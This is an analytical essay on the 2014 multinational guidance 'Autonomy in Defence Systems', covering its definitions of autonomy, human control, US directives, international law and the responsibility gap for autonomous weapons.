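# The 2014 MCDC policy guidance on autonomy in defence systems

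## The project, its participants and its methods

In October 2014 seven nations and a NATO command published recommendations on autonomous military systems, which complete tasks without human intervention. *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014), hereafter the guidance, advises senior defence ministry officials, industry and academia. It mainly argues that policy should focus on which functions of a machine are autonomous and how much control people keep over them, and that existing international law applies to such machines. Its roughly thirty pages cover definitions, military benefits, law, ethics, human factors and public debate. The guidance is the public product of the project "Role of Autonomous Systems in Gaining Operational Access", which ran in 2013 and 2014 as part of the Multinational Capability Development Campaign.

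### The campaign and the problem of access

The US Joint Staff set up the campaign in 2013 as a programme in which allied and partner armed forces work on shared problems. Its purpose is to fill gaps in coalitions' abilities through means other than new equipment, such as doctrine, training and procedures, according to Robinson's *Born Multinational* (2018), an account from inside the programme. The campaign replaced a series of multinational experiments that US Joint Forces Command had begun in 2001, according to the European Defence Agency's *MCDC Campaign 2013-2014* (2013). Nineteen nations, NATO and the European Union took part in the 2013–2014 cycle. The campaign continued long after that cycle, and the British government added a new publication to its page on the programme, *Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC)* (2017), as late as December 2024.

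NATO is one of many members of the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC) and takes part through Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command responsible for developing future military capability. ACT's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, led the autonomy project. The United States runs the campaign. A later MCDC overview, *Closing the Gaps in Multinational Operation*, describes a steering group of senior officers under an American chair, national directors who manage the work for each member, and a secretariat provided by the Joint Staff. It emphasises ad hoc coalitions over standing alliances. A document from the campaign is therefore not NATO policy, even when a NATO command drafted it.

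Members propose problems and then try to recruit a team. Robinson reports that a proposal goes ahead if it attracts enough interest and resources, and that a cycle lasts 24 months, with six for planning, sixteen for production and two for approval. He was writing in the programme's third cycle, and the first may have been less orderly. The team behind a campaign project consists of members who wanted the work done and could spare people for it. This is a reasonable way to get a handbook written, but it means the results are weak evidence of national opinion.

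The 2013–2014 cycle had seven projects, or "focus areas", according to *Combined Operations from the Sea Through the Littorals*, a page from COE CSW, the NATO-accredited naval centre that helped to lead one of them. Their shared theme was "combined operational access", where operational access means the ability to get forces into an area, including one that an opponent defends, with enough freedom to carry out their mission. The previous campaign, Multinational Experiment 7 (2013), had focused for two years on access to the "global commons", the areas that no state controls, such as the high seas. The European Defence Agency called the new theme the next logical step.

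American planning was moving in the same direction. In January 2012 the Pentagon had released its Joint Operational Access Concept, a response to anti-access and area denial, the planners' term for the weapons and methods a defender uses to keep an opponent out. The official release, as quoted in beSpacific's *DOD Joint Operational Access Concept*, lists thirty capabilities that a future force would need. Defense Daily reported one reason for the urgency, a warning from Major General Craig Franklin of the Joint Staff that even poor states could buy access-denial technology on the open market. The US Department of Defense then gave the concept a prominent place in its 2014 budget for joint experimentation. The campaign probably took its theme from this concept, an inference based on the Joint Staff's backing of both and their nearly identical wording.

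A commander can send an unmanned aircraft or boat where a crew would be at too much risk, but a remotely controlled machine depends on a data link, which a capable defender will try to cut. Kuptel and Williams note that autonomous functions let a platform navigate, keep track of its surroundings and diagnose its own faults without regular control signals. Such a platform may also replan its mission when a link goes down. An adversary's autonomous machines would have the same advantage, because jamming is less useful against a machine that does not need the signal. Otherwise, access appears only in the project's title and in passing mentions, and most of the guidance would read much the same if the campaign had had a different theme.

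### Who took part

According to the team's problem statement, coalitions needed to understand autonomous systems better, to make their forces interoperable, and to have "guidance for the development of, use of, and defence against, autonomous systems". Defence against autonomous systems received the least attention, and the guidance covers it in one paragraph, in a list of priorities for further research.

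Seven nations contributed to the project: Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union were observers. Under the campaign's later rules, a contributor supplies experts, facilities or money, while an observer follows the work without committing resources. The distinction was not strict, since the guidance credits the Netherlands, an observer, with a "substantial contribution". Austria, Finland and Switzerland were outside NATO at the time. France, a major European military power, is on neither list.

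Lieutenant Colonel Artur Kuptel, ACT's national director in the campaign, and Andrew Williams, its lead analyst, are named on behalf of the authors. Williams, a former analyst at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, also carried out the study of definitions. There is little public information about the other individuals involved. One identifiable participant is Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine officer and doctoral student in law who had worked with unmanned systems as a forward air controller in Afghanistan.

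### Five studies and one documented method

The guidance condenses five studies, which the participants divided among themselves as follows.

| Study | Lead | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | ACT headquarters | The meaning of autonomy |
| Law | Switzerland | Legal issues, mainly for weapon systems with autonomous capability |
| Human factors and ethics | United States and ACT headquarters | Future ethical, organisational and psychological implications |
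| Military operations | ACT headquarters | Operational benefits and challenges |
| Technology | Czech Republic | Key technical developments and challenges |

ACT thus led or co-led three of the five studies. In the guidance, human factors and ethics became two separate chapters. Technology has no chapter and appears only in the closing pages, as a list of supporting fields such as sensing, pattern recognition and planning software. The chapter on public awareness does not correspond to any of the five studies.

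Little about how the teams reached their findings is public. For the legal study, Kuptel and Williams mention a review by an "internationally recognized panel" of experts, without naming the members or saying how they settled disagreements. The full studies and records of the workshops and seminars are in a separate report, the Proceedings, which readers have to request from the campaign's secretariat. The guidance omits all source citations for clarity and refers readers to the Proceedings for them, so someone who has only the guidance cannot trace a factual claim to its evidence.

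The study of definitions is the exception, because Williams later described his method in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, which ACT published in 2015. He gathered competing definitions of seven terms, among them "unmanned", "robot", "automatic" and "autonomous", and looked for common themes. His sources were mostly public and came from dictionaries, standards bodies, defence ministries and NATO's own glossary. He found that the terms were confused with one another. Four recent definitions of "robot", for example, could not be distinguished from definitions of "autonomous system".

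Williams then built a typology that breaks autonomy down into its basic components. An autonomous agent in this scheme has goals, senses its own state and the outside world, interprets what it senses, works out possible courses of action, chooses among them, evaluates the consequences and adapts. He took the draft to several workshops of subject-matter experts and revised it based on their feedback.

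Two of the revisions appear in the published definition of autonomous functioning. Computer scientists at the workshops suggested adding a reference to computer programming that interacts with the external environment. Without it, a definition based on the basic meaning of autonomy would have covered insects as well as machines. Workshop participants also favoured a looser test: earlier definitions counted a system as autonomous only if it showed the whole set of characteristics, whereas the final wording lists behaviours that autonomous functioning "may include".

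Williams writes that the workshops "validated" his initial findings, which overstates what he goes on to describe. One workshop discussed the seven components at length but reached no consensus on how best to characterise an autonomous system. He does not report how many experts attended, how the organisers chose them or where they disagreed. He documents a consultation that improved a draft, and he wrote that draft himself. The lack of consensus does make it easier to understand why the guidance presents its definition as a suggestion and advises against defining "autonomous system" at all.

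Workshops of this kind often ask experts to judge vignettes, which are short descriptions of a single operational situation. The guidance contains no vignettes, only brief examples such as a bomb-disposal robot that looks like a toy and attracts children. Neither a vignette from the project nor a copy of the Proceedings has turned up in public sources so far. Readers therefore cannot check which situations the experts had in mind when they concluded that the necessary degree of human control depends on the situation, or whether they would have agreed on the degree needed in a particular case.

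### Scope and standing

The guidance treats air, land and sea systems together. It covers autonomy in both manned and unmanned platforms, with or without weapons. Kuptel and Williams acknowledge the importance of space and cyberspace but leave both out. They regard cyber attack and defence systems as a subset of autonomous systems, and the project's experts recommended separate research on them.

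The guidance mainly covers issues that governments should address within five years, which from October 2014 meant by late 2019. Kuptel and Williams add that many of the issues concern developments expected decades later. These two timeframes fit together a little awkwardly. A ministry could act at once on advice about weapons reviews (a state's legal checks on new weapons), but Kuptel and Williams considered a machine that might one day judge acceptable harm to civilians far beyond the technology of the time.

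The guidance is a non-binding recommendation for nations and organisations to consider. It does not necessarily reflect the official view of any of them, including those that helped to write it.

### The debate of 2012–2014

Outside the military programmes, the debate was narrower and concerned whether a machine should be allowed to choose and attack a human target. Human Rights Watch argued against such weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, saying that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards and would also weaken safeguards that lie outside the law. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in November of the same year. In *Out of the Loop*, the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) called the Human Rights Watch position "forceful and unambiguous" and set out to answer it.

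Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, records that about 65 campaigners from 30 non-governmental organisations met in London in April 2013 to discuss the new coalition's way forward. The same month Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, completed a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". His definition, reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Heyns called for a moratorium, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted in its review of 2014.

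The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had first raised concerns in 2011, brought together officials from 21 states and 13 individual experts in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014. In its report of the meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the ICRC found that only two states had published a policy on these weapons. The United States required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the United Kingdom ruled out the autonomous release of weapons. Kuptel and Williams, reviewing existing policy seven months later, describe the American directive but do not mention the British policy, although Britain was one of their seven contributors.

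States met informally at the United Nations on 13–16 May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014) calls it the first multilateral meeting on the topic. The states agreed to discuss it again in November. In October, when the guidance appeared, Croatia sponsored an event on fully autonomous weapons at the UN in New York. CNAS's *UN Side Meeting in New York on Autonomous Weapons* (2014) lists a Nobel peace laureate and the technology chief of a robotics company among the speakers.

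The guidance gives advocacy groups some of the credit for the Geneva meeting. But Kuptel and Williams call the term "killer robots" potentially ambiguous, and they complain that media accounts confuse a system's purpose with the autonomy of some of its functions. The two sides differ partly because they started with different functions. Heyns defined his subject by a single one, the selection and engagement of targets, and everything he feared followed from it. The project began with any task that a machine might complete unaided, including navigation and fuel management, and then turned to weapons.

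## What "autonomous" means and how much human control to keep

"Autonomy" literally means self-government, and Kuptel and Williams reserve the word in that sense for sentient and intelligent creatures. Machines do not govern themselves. A machine called autonomous performs some functions unaided, such as navigation, sensor adjustment or fuel management, while people control the rest. A large platform may have millions of functions, so the phrase "autonomous system" does not specify which of them run without people. They therefore advise that policy should name the function and state how much control people keep over it.

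The first two steps add little to the argument. Etymology is a poor guide to technical usage, and engineers can define "autonomous" however they like if they state the definition. The point about parts and wholes doesn't depend on the claim about sentient creatures. A ministry that buys an "autonomous" vehicle still has to find out whether it steers itself, picks its own destination or fires its own gun.

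Kuptel and Williams compare "autonomous" with "radio-enabled". It may have made sense to single out platforms with radios when radios were new, but the label is useless now that nearly all platforms have them. Kuptel and Williams expect "autonomous" to become useless in the same way. The analogy is fair as a point about the label, but it does less to address the worry behind it. A radio does not take over a choice that a person used to make, and people may reasonably want a word for machines that do.

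The guidance accepts that people will keep saying "autonomous system", and suggests that officials add the project's definition as a caveat in their documents and speeches. It then uses the term freely, including in its formal recommendations on law.

### Autonomous and automated functions

The guidance's suggested definition covers only functions. Autonomous functioning is the ability of a system, platform or piece of software to "complete a task without human intervention", using behaviour that results from the interaction of its programming with the external environment. That behaviour may include problem solving, adaptation to unexpected situations, self-direction and learning. An automated function also runs without human intervention, but its inputs, rules and outputs are fixed and its behaviour is "deterministic and largely predictable". In his chapter of Williams and Scharre's 2015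 book, Williams concludes that most of the defence systems people then called autonomous would be better described as automatic, a conclusion that does not appear in the guidance.

Williams distinguishes automatic from autonomous systems by their repeatability. An automatic system always gives the same output for the same input, while an autonomous one may not. In a footnote, he considers the objection that an autonomous process could count as a very complicated automatic one if engineers know the probabilities of all its possible outputs. He grants this for some types of algorithm but doubts that anyone could build useful systems from them. He argues that a truly self-governing machine would need algorithms that evolve and adapt, so people could predict its overall behaviour but not each action.

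Neural networks make that reply hard to defend. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights, which engineers can freeze before use. A frozen network that labels camera images will normally give the same image the same label every time. Its rules are fixed and it no longer learns, so by those criteria it is automated. But nobody can work out from the weights how it will label an image unlike those it learned from, so it may not be "largely predictable". Kuptel and Williams treat determinism and predictability as if they always went together, but a frozen network can be deterministic without being predictable. Predictability matters more to a ministry, and it depends on how well the tests covered the conditions of use.

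The distinction also puts some dangerous devices in the more reassuring category of "automated". A simple land mine is automated because it has one input, one rule and one output, but it kills without anyone deciding that it should. Williams accepts that the difference between automatic and autonomous is "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much human control is appropriate, and thinks the distinction is needed only to understand what autonomy is.

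The American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who edited the book with Williams, offers a clearer scheme in his own chapter. He finds that people use "autonomy" for three different things:

- the command relationship, meaning whether the machine waits for a person's approval, works under a supervisor who can intervene, or works with nobody able to intervene;
- the sophistication of the machine's decision-making;
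- the type of decision or function that the machine takes over.

The items on Scharre's list vary independently. He points out that a mine and a toaster both use simple mechanical switches and both work without supervision once someone has set them off, yet they carry very different risks because they do different jobs. Kuptel and Williams advise ministries to look at the level of human control and the type of decision, which are the first and last items on the list. Their contrast between autonomous and automated functions concerns only sophistication, so they could have dropped it without weakening their advice.

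### Systems, platforms and levels

Williams's chapter also distinguishes the platform, which carries out the operational task, from the system, which is the whole capability, including crew, control station and data links. A Predator drone is an unmanned platform, but it is part of a manned system because it has a ground crew. Since defence systems generally include people somewhere, Williams concludes that a completely autonomous system is impossible.

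He offers some examples of careful wording. In one, designers have "autonomised" a reconnaissance plane's flight, target selection and data processing, and whether the plane has a crew is irrelevant. Another describes a system for disarming improvised bombs as autonomous within limits that control-station staff set and monitor. A third describes a tiny, flying, target-selecting sensor as "completely autonomous" after it receives its initial instructions. This last example is hard to reconcile with his claim that complete autonomy is impossible. He can use the phrase because he defines the system as the sensor alone, without the people who instructed it. Stating the boundary is good practice, but a manufacturer or a critic could choose one that makes a machine sound more or less autonomous.

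Williams reviews the scales engineers had long used to try to measure autonomy in levels. Sheridan's ten-level scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. Williams objects that these numbers only rank the levels, so level six is not twice as autonomous as level three, and that the scale does not refer to any particular function.

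More elaborate scales had other problems. A NASA team defined eight levels for each of four activities: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A machine could then score high on gathering data and low on deciding, which is more realistic, but the scheme allows 4,096 (8⁴) different profiles and has no obvious way to rank them. (Williams's own formula for the number of combinations gives too high a number because it lets a machine have two levels for one activity and none for another.) In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed many such studies and recommended abandoning levels, having found that a system could be at more than one level at the same point in a mission. It preferred to record which tasks the person and the computer each perform, and how that division changes between phases of a mission.

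### The British and American definitions

Britain and the United States, by contrast, needed definitions to decide which weapons a policy covered. The British defence ministry defined autonomy very narrowly. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which Williams quotes, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. This is close to Kuptel and Williams's opening premises, since a machine would need something like a mind to understand intent. But while they used the idea to direct attention towards human control, the ministry used it to say that such weapons did not exist and that it had no plans to acquire them.

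*Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argues that this promise constrained nothing, because Britain could keep adding autonomy to its weapons without ever reaching the threshold. A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence asked for a definition the same as or similar to that of other countries, but the government rejected calls for a change. A 2018 ministry concept note kept the old definition but added that it could be "more useful" to treat autonomy as a relative capability to accomplish a task. Article 36 welcomed this and advised against rushing to a new definition. It wanted the ministry to explain what human control is necessary when the military identifies targets and uses force against them. This is very close to the advice of Kuptel and Williams, although Article 36 wants a new treaty.

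The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by a "human operator". This is almost the same test that Heyns, the UN rapporteur, uses. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The test doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is, and existing machines can meet it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies.

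The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible Pentagon office, had told Breaking Defense the previous year that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles by shooting at incoming objects such as missiles. The new version keeps the earlier requirement for appropriate human judgment.

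The 2023 definition refers to an "operator" where the earlier one had "human operator". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that this leaves room for software to act as the operator. A weapon that took its targets from such an operator might then count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review. Scharre, in a commentary that the article quotes, maintains that the core of the definition is unchanged. His argument is stronger, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. The article replies that in American law a company can be a person too, but that is a strained reading of a manual for weapons crews.

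The boundary between the two American categories is a more serious problem. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one as members of a group that an operator selected, or whether that would count as the drones selecting targets themselves. The same aircraft could also be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its user's rules. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage.

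CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by the analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, also objects that people read the directive as applying to the drone or missile that delivers the force, although the important choice may happen in the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover that software as well. A ministry that followed the guidance and listed functions would already have target assignment on its list, wherever the computer was. But the guidance's definition covers autopilots as well as weapons, so officials cannot use it to decide which projects need special approval, as they can with the American test, at least in clear cases.

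The American directive may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the memorandum as a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that there was still no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

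### Benefits, trade-offs and five factors

Kuptel and Williams list eight operational benefits of autonomy but give no figures for any of them. Operators have less to do and make fewer mistakes. They can give a machine a goal instead of detailed instructions, and it processes information faster than a person. The two benefits that matter for access are fewer real-time commands and the ability to replan after losing a link, though the machine may depend more on other kinds of data link. Operators may need less skill, and they can train on simulators that run the same algorithms as the real machine. Autonomy also supports unmanned platforms, which can go further and stay longer.

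The policy guidance describes four trade-offs, the most important of which is between human and machine control. In his chapter, Scharre illustrates the pressure for machine control with defences against missiles and rockets, where an attack can leave people too little time to respond. He counts at least 30 nations that had or were developing human-supervised systems of this kind.

The second trade-off is between optimal performance and resilience, because an algorithm tuned for familiar situations may do badly in others. Scharre calls machine intelligence "brittle" for this reason. This is in some tension with the guidance's own definition of autonomous functioning, which lists adaptation to unexpected situations as one of its features. Efficiency also competes with responsiveness, because a machine that saves computing power by sticking to its plan is less ready to make a new one. Finally,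 autonomous functions move decisions from the control station to the platforms, which can speed up reactions but makes the force harder to direct from the centre.

Kuptel and Williams give policymakers five factors to consider when setting the level of human control: the type of decision that passes to the machine, the command relationship between human and machine, the operating environment, the risk if the machine decides wrongly, and the particular military benefit. To test how much these factors settle, suppose an army installs the same navigation software in an unarmed supply truck and an armed drone. A person enters the destination, and the software picks the route and changes it if something blocks the way or the data link fails. The software has no part in selecting targets or firing.

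| Factor | Supply truck | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Route and speed on the ground | Route and speed in the air, and therefore where the weapon is |
| Command relationship | A convoy commander nearby can stop it | A distant operator may lose contact |
| Operating environment | Roads with civilian traffic | Fairly empty airspace, possibly defended or near a border |
| Risk of a wrong decision | It hits a pedestrian or drives into an ambush | It crosses a border or carries a weapon to the wrong place |
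| Military benefit | Drivers stay off dangerous roads | The mission can continue despite jamming |

Although the drone is armed, it may need less control than the truck for much of its journey. There is little for it to hit on the way to its destination, while the truck may need someone ready to brake in every village. Near a target, the drone needs closer control than the truck, and a person should probably confirm where it is before anyone releases a weapon. The factors therefore support different levels of control at different stages of a journey, much as the Defense Science Board had suggested.

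They do not settle what those levels should be, because Kuptel and Williams give them no weights or thresholds. Two ministries could fill in this table identically and still disagree about whether the drone should carry on or turn back after losing its link. The American directive would not help them much either. It excludes the truck because the truck is unarmed. It covers the drone, but a weapon that navigates by itself does not count as autonomous if a person still selects the targets.

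Kuptel and Williams add one rule, that designers should always provide a way to raise or lower the level of human control, since commanders remain responsible for the machines under their command. This rule is probably more useful than the list of factors, because it does not require anyone to decide the right level in advance.

### When two nations' teams meet

A person can use that control only if they know what the machine is doing. Kuptel and Williams define situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Operators tend to lose some of this awareness as functions become autonomous, because they no longer perform the steps themselves. The loss can be worse in a coalition. If one nation's drone changes course to avoid jamming, its own operator may notice late, and a neighbouring nation's team, which is operating its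 own machines, may notice even later. That team may also have wrong expectations, because nations differ in what they allow a machine to do on its own.

Kuptel and Williams recommend procedures for these points of contact, so that each side understands what its counterparts are doing and might do next. Every partner should know which functions are autonomous, which decisions are left to the technology, and how the machines interact with people and with one another. They also call for an agreed standard for expressing the level of human control. This is sensible, but Williams's objections to scales of autonomy would also apply to a single scale of control. The drone in the constructed case would need one rating for navigation and another for weapon release, and either might change during the flight. An ally would learn more from a short list of functions, with the person who can override each,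 than from a number.

One claimed benefit of autonomy is that it may reduce the skill an operator needs for a given task, but the chapter on human factors also recommends new training for a more technical battlefield and new structures for managing many unmanned platforms at once. Scharre likewise expects that supervising complex machines in combat will place new demands on the selection and education of personnel.

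### Whether autonomy saves money

Kuptel and Williams leave cost off their list of benefits because they found very little rigorous analysis of it. They recommend that ministries evaluate each system over its whole life and against several alternatives. They also warn that comparisons of manned and unmanned platforms are often based on a task originally designed around a crew. They note that many recent unmanned deployments had needed more people than expected to process data and to oversee and maintain the platforms.

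The guidance is less cautious about savings elsewhere. Its entries on skills and simulators both mention them, and its ethics chapter includes lower cost among the possible benefits of widespread use. Because the chapter presents this only as a possibility, it does not flatly contradict the earlier finding. But it goes on to say that, because lower risk and cost are possible, policymakers are "obligated to consider" widespread use. Possible savings that nobody has demonstrated are a weak basis even for an obligation to consider something.

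Later experience supports the more cautious passages, at least on staffing. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small piloted drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander. More autonomy might reduce that number, and Bondar and Mande expect software to do so. The drones are cheap, but a cost estimate that left out the people needed to use them would confuse the platform with the system, which Williams had warned against.

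## Law, responsibility and the ethics of delegating force

Kuptel and Williams conclude that existing international law applies fully to machines with autonomous functions and does not prohibit them. The legal panel behind this conclusion examined the weapon itself, its use in combat and the use of force outside armed conflict.

### The weapon and its review

No rule of international law specifically prohibits autonomous functions in weapons. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof agrees in her chapter of Williams and Scharre's 2015 book, and adds that no treaty at the time specifically addressed such weapons. States were already using some of them, but their practice had not become customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as law.

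Two general rules still limit the design of any weapon. Its users must be able to aim it at a lawful target and limit its effects, which excludes biological weapons. It must also not cause unnecessary suffering, which excludes poisoned bullets. Crootof sees no reason why autonomous weapons as a class should break either rule, though a particular design might.

Kuptel and Williams make their conclusion conditional, but they word the condition in two ways. In one passage, states may delegate military functions to systems "capable of being used" in compliance with the law. In another, the systems must be capable of performing their functions in compliance with it. The first wording is much easier to satisfy. A missile that circles over an area and strikes any large vehicle it detects would meet it, because an army could lawfully use the missile over a desert that contains only enemy tanks. The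 same missile would probably fail under the second wording, because it cannot tell a tank from a bus. Crootof applies the easier test. She accepts that autonomous weapons generally cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, but considers their use lawful in places with few civilians, such as the demilitarised zone in Korea.

Before fielding a new weapon, each party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must determine under Article 36 whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The protocol had 173 parties when Crootof wrote. Kuptel and Williams say that states in general must conduct such reviews, which goes a little further than the treaty. Crootof reports that many weapon-producing states outside the protocol accept the duty, and that many lawyers regard it as customary law.

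The review covers much more than targeting. Crootof's chapter largely surveys the other law that may apply, including the law of the sea, space law and telecommunications law. For example, a foreign ship may pass through a state's coastal waters, but not while collecting information that harms that state's defence. An unmanned patrol boat that records everything around it might break this rule without using force.

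Each state conducts its own reviews, and their reliability depends on the tests behind them. Kuptel and Williams suggest that designers build in ways to audit a system and keep its data, which would help states show that they complied with the law. In her chapter of Williams and Scharre's book, Roberta Arnold, a Swiss military lawyer who belonged to the project's legal study group, writes that states should take growing unpredictability into account when they test new systems. If a software update or further learning changes how a weapon picks its targets, the state would have to repeat the review for it to remain meaningful.

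### Combat and policing

Three duties govern each attack in an armed conflict. Distinction requires the attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid that harm. People owe these duties, whatever the weapon does. Kuptel and Williams's test is whether commanders and operators were "reasonably justified" in using the system in that particular environment. They do not demand perfection, but they expect commanders to understand fully how the machine will respond.

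Most of the legal judgement is made at launch, and it gets harder the longer the weapon then operates by itself. Crootof points out that proportionality already involves weighing things that nobody can measure on one scale. A commander who approves a missile with a two-minute flight is assessing a scene that will hardly change, but one who sends a drone to hunt for a day has to estimate who will be standing near targets that nobody has found yet.

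The rules on using force are stricter outside armed conflict. The law of armed conflict allows a soldier to attack enemy combatants because of their status, even if they pose no threat at that moment. Human rights law, which may govern policing, crowd control and guard duty, allows lethal force only in response to a person's behaviour. A machine would have to judge whether someone poses an immediate danger to life, how much harm force would do, and whether any gentler means remain. Kuptel and Williams expect that machines without these abilities would violate human rights, so human operators would have to take part.

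Coalitions face a further problem because states disagree about how the law of armed conflict and human rights law fit together. Crootof describes three positions. In the first, the law of armed conflict displaces human rights law entirely. In the second, lawyers interpret the two bodies of law to be consistent with each other. The third does the same but adds a rule for conflicts that interpretation cannot resolve. Two allies guarding one base with the same armed robot might therefore disagree about whether it may shoot an intruder for being an enemy fighter, or only for being about to kill someone.

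### When a state has to answer

Even a weapon that passes its review may kill people it should not. Kuptel and Williams consider the existing rules on state responsibility adequate for such cases, and Arnold explains why. She relies on articles drawn up in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body that works to codify international law. Under these articles, the acts of a state's armed forces count as acts of the state, even when soldiers exceed their instructions. Arnold applies the same rule to a malfunctioning weapon. Nobody has to prove personal guilt. A state can plead that an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance impossible, but not if its own negligence or recklessness caused the harm.

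On this view, states need no new treaty to settle to whom a machine's act should be attributed. The argument is persuasive, but its conclusion is narrow. Arnold quotes the commission's warning that attributing an act to a state does not make it unlawful. Suppose commanders take every feasible precaution and a machine still hits a school because of an unforeseeable error. The strike would be the state's act, but the state may not have broken the law of armed conflict, which does not prohibit every civilian death, and in that case the families would have no breach to complain of.

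Even when a breach is clear, victims may have nowhere to take their case. Only another state can bring a claim under the law of state responsibility. Individuals have to turn to human rights law, criminal law or civil suits, and national courts usually grant foreign states immunity from civil suits over abuses committed abroad, according to Crootof. Kuptel and Williams recognise the lack of remedies as the main practical problem, but leave it for a more general solution because it affects ordinary weapons too.

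### The responsibility gap

Kuptel and Williams write that operators, commanders and other superiors remain liable for the war crimes they commit or order through an autonomous system, and for those they fail to prevent, report or prosecute, but that this liability is "subject to the requirements of subjective criminal intent". A court can generally convict someone of a war crime only if that person acted with intent or knowledge, and when a machine does something unforeseeable, there may be no one who had either.

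Heyns, the UN rapporteur, warned of a "responsibility vacuum" in his April 2013 report. Those he thought might be held responsible included programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the machine and political leaders. He questioned whether commanders would understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal liability. He argued that using a weapon should be unlawful if nobody could be held responsible for what it did.

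The objection is strong in some cases and weak in others. A drone built to hunt armoured vehicles might destroy a column of farm tractors. If the commander sent it there to kill the farmers, the commander is plainly guilty. If test reports had warned that the drone confused tractors with armour and the commander sent it over farmland anyway, a prosecutor has a case, though its strength depends on whether the court accepts recklessness in place of intent. If the drone had passed every test and nobody had reason to expect the mistake, no one had the state of mind that the crime requires, whereas a pilot who knowingly fired on the same tractors would have been guilty.

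Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a person always decides how to program the weapon and whether to launch it, and that commanders answer for unlawful attacks they knew of or should have foreseen. Mark Roorda, the Dutch marine officer who took part in the project, offers NATO's targeting process as a practical safeguard. According to the preface of Williams and Scharre's book, which summarises his chapter, people decide the legal, ethical and operational questions at each stage of that process before any system goes into action. Such a process should leave evidence of what a commander knew, but it cannot make anyone guilty if everyone did their job properly.

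Arnold does not claim to close the gap. She writes that the concern is generally about individuals, not states, and refers victims to other branches of law. Crootof leaves open who should answer when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. It might be the operator, the programmer or the manufacturer, depending on the circumstances. She would let national legal systems try different solutions first, then apply the successful ones internationally.

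Blameless accidents already happen. A pilot whose bomb goes astray because of an undetectable fault is not a criminal. But if machines take over more of the choices that soldiers used to make, there may be more wrongful deaths for which no one is guilty, because a machine, unlike a soldier, cannot be guilty of choosing wrongly. The doctrine of superior responsibility helps less than Kuptel and Williams suggest. It makes commanders liable for the crimes of their subordinates, but a machine that lacks free will and culpability, as Kuptel and Williams say it does, cannot commit a crime.

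Kuptel and Williams are also less confident in their chapter on ethics, where they expect responsibility for a malfunction to be "more difficult" to determine than with traditional systems. They ask policymakers to define how much of it falls on the designer, the commander and the operator. That is good advice, and it implies that existing law has not settled the matter.

### Malfunction, misuse, consequences and benefits

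The ethics chapter defines a malfunction as an action inconsistent with what the system is meant to do. The main fear is a weapon that fails to tell civilians from combatants. Kuptel and Williams also discuss how much unintended harm to civilians is acceptable. They want people to make this judgement until machines can do so reliably. Chris Mayer, an army officer and philosopher at the US military academy at West Point, gives an example of a malfunction in his chapter of Williams and Scharre's book. In 2007 a semi-autonomous South African army weapon killed nine of the army's own soldiers and wounded 14.

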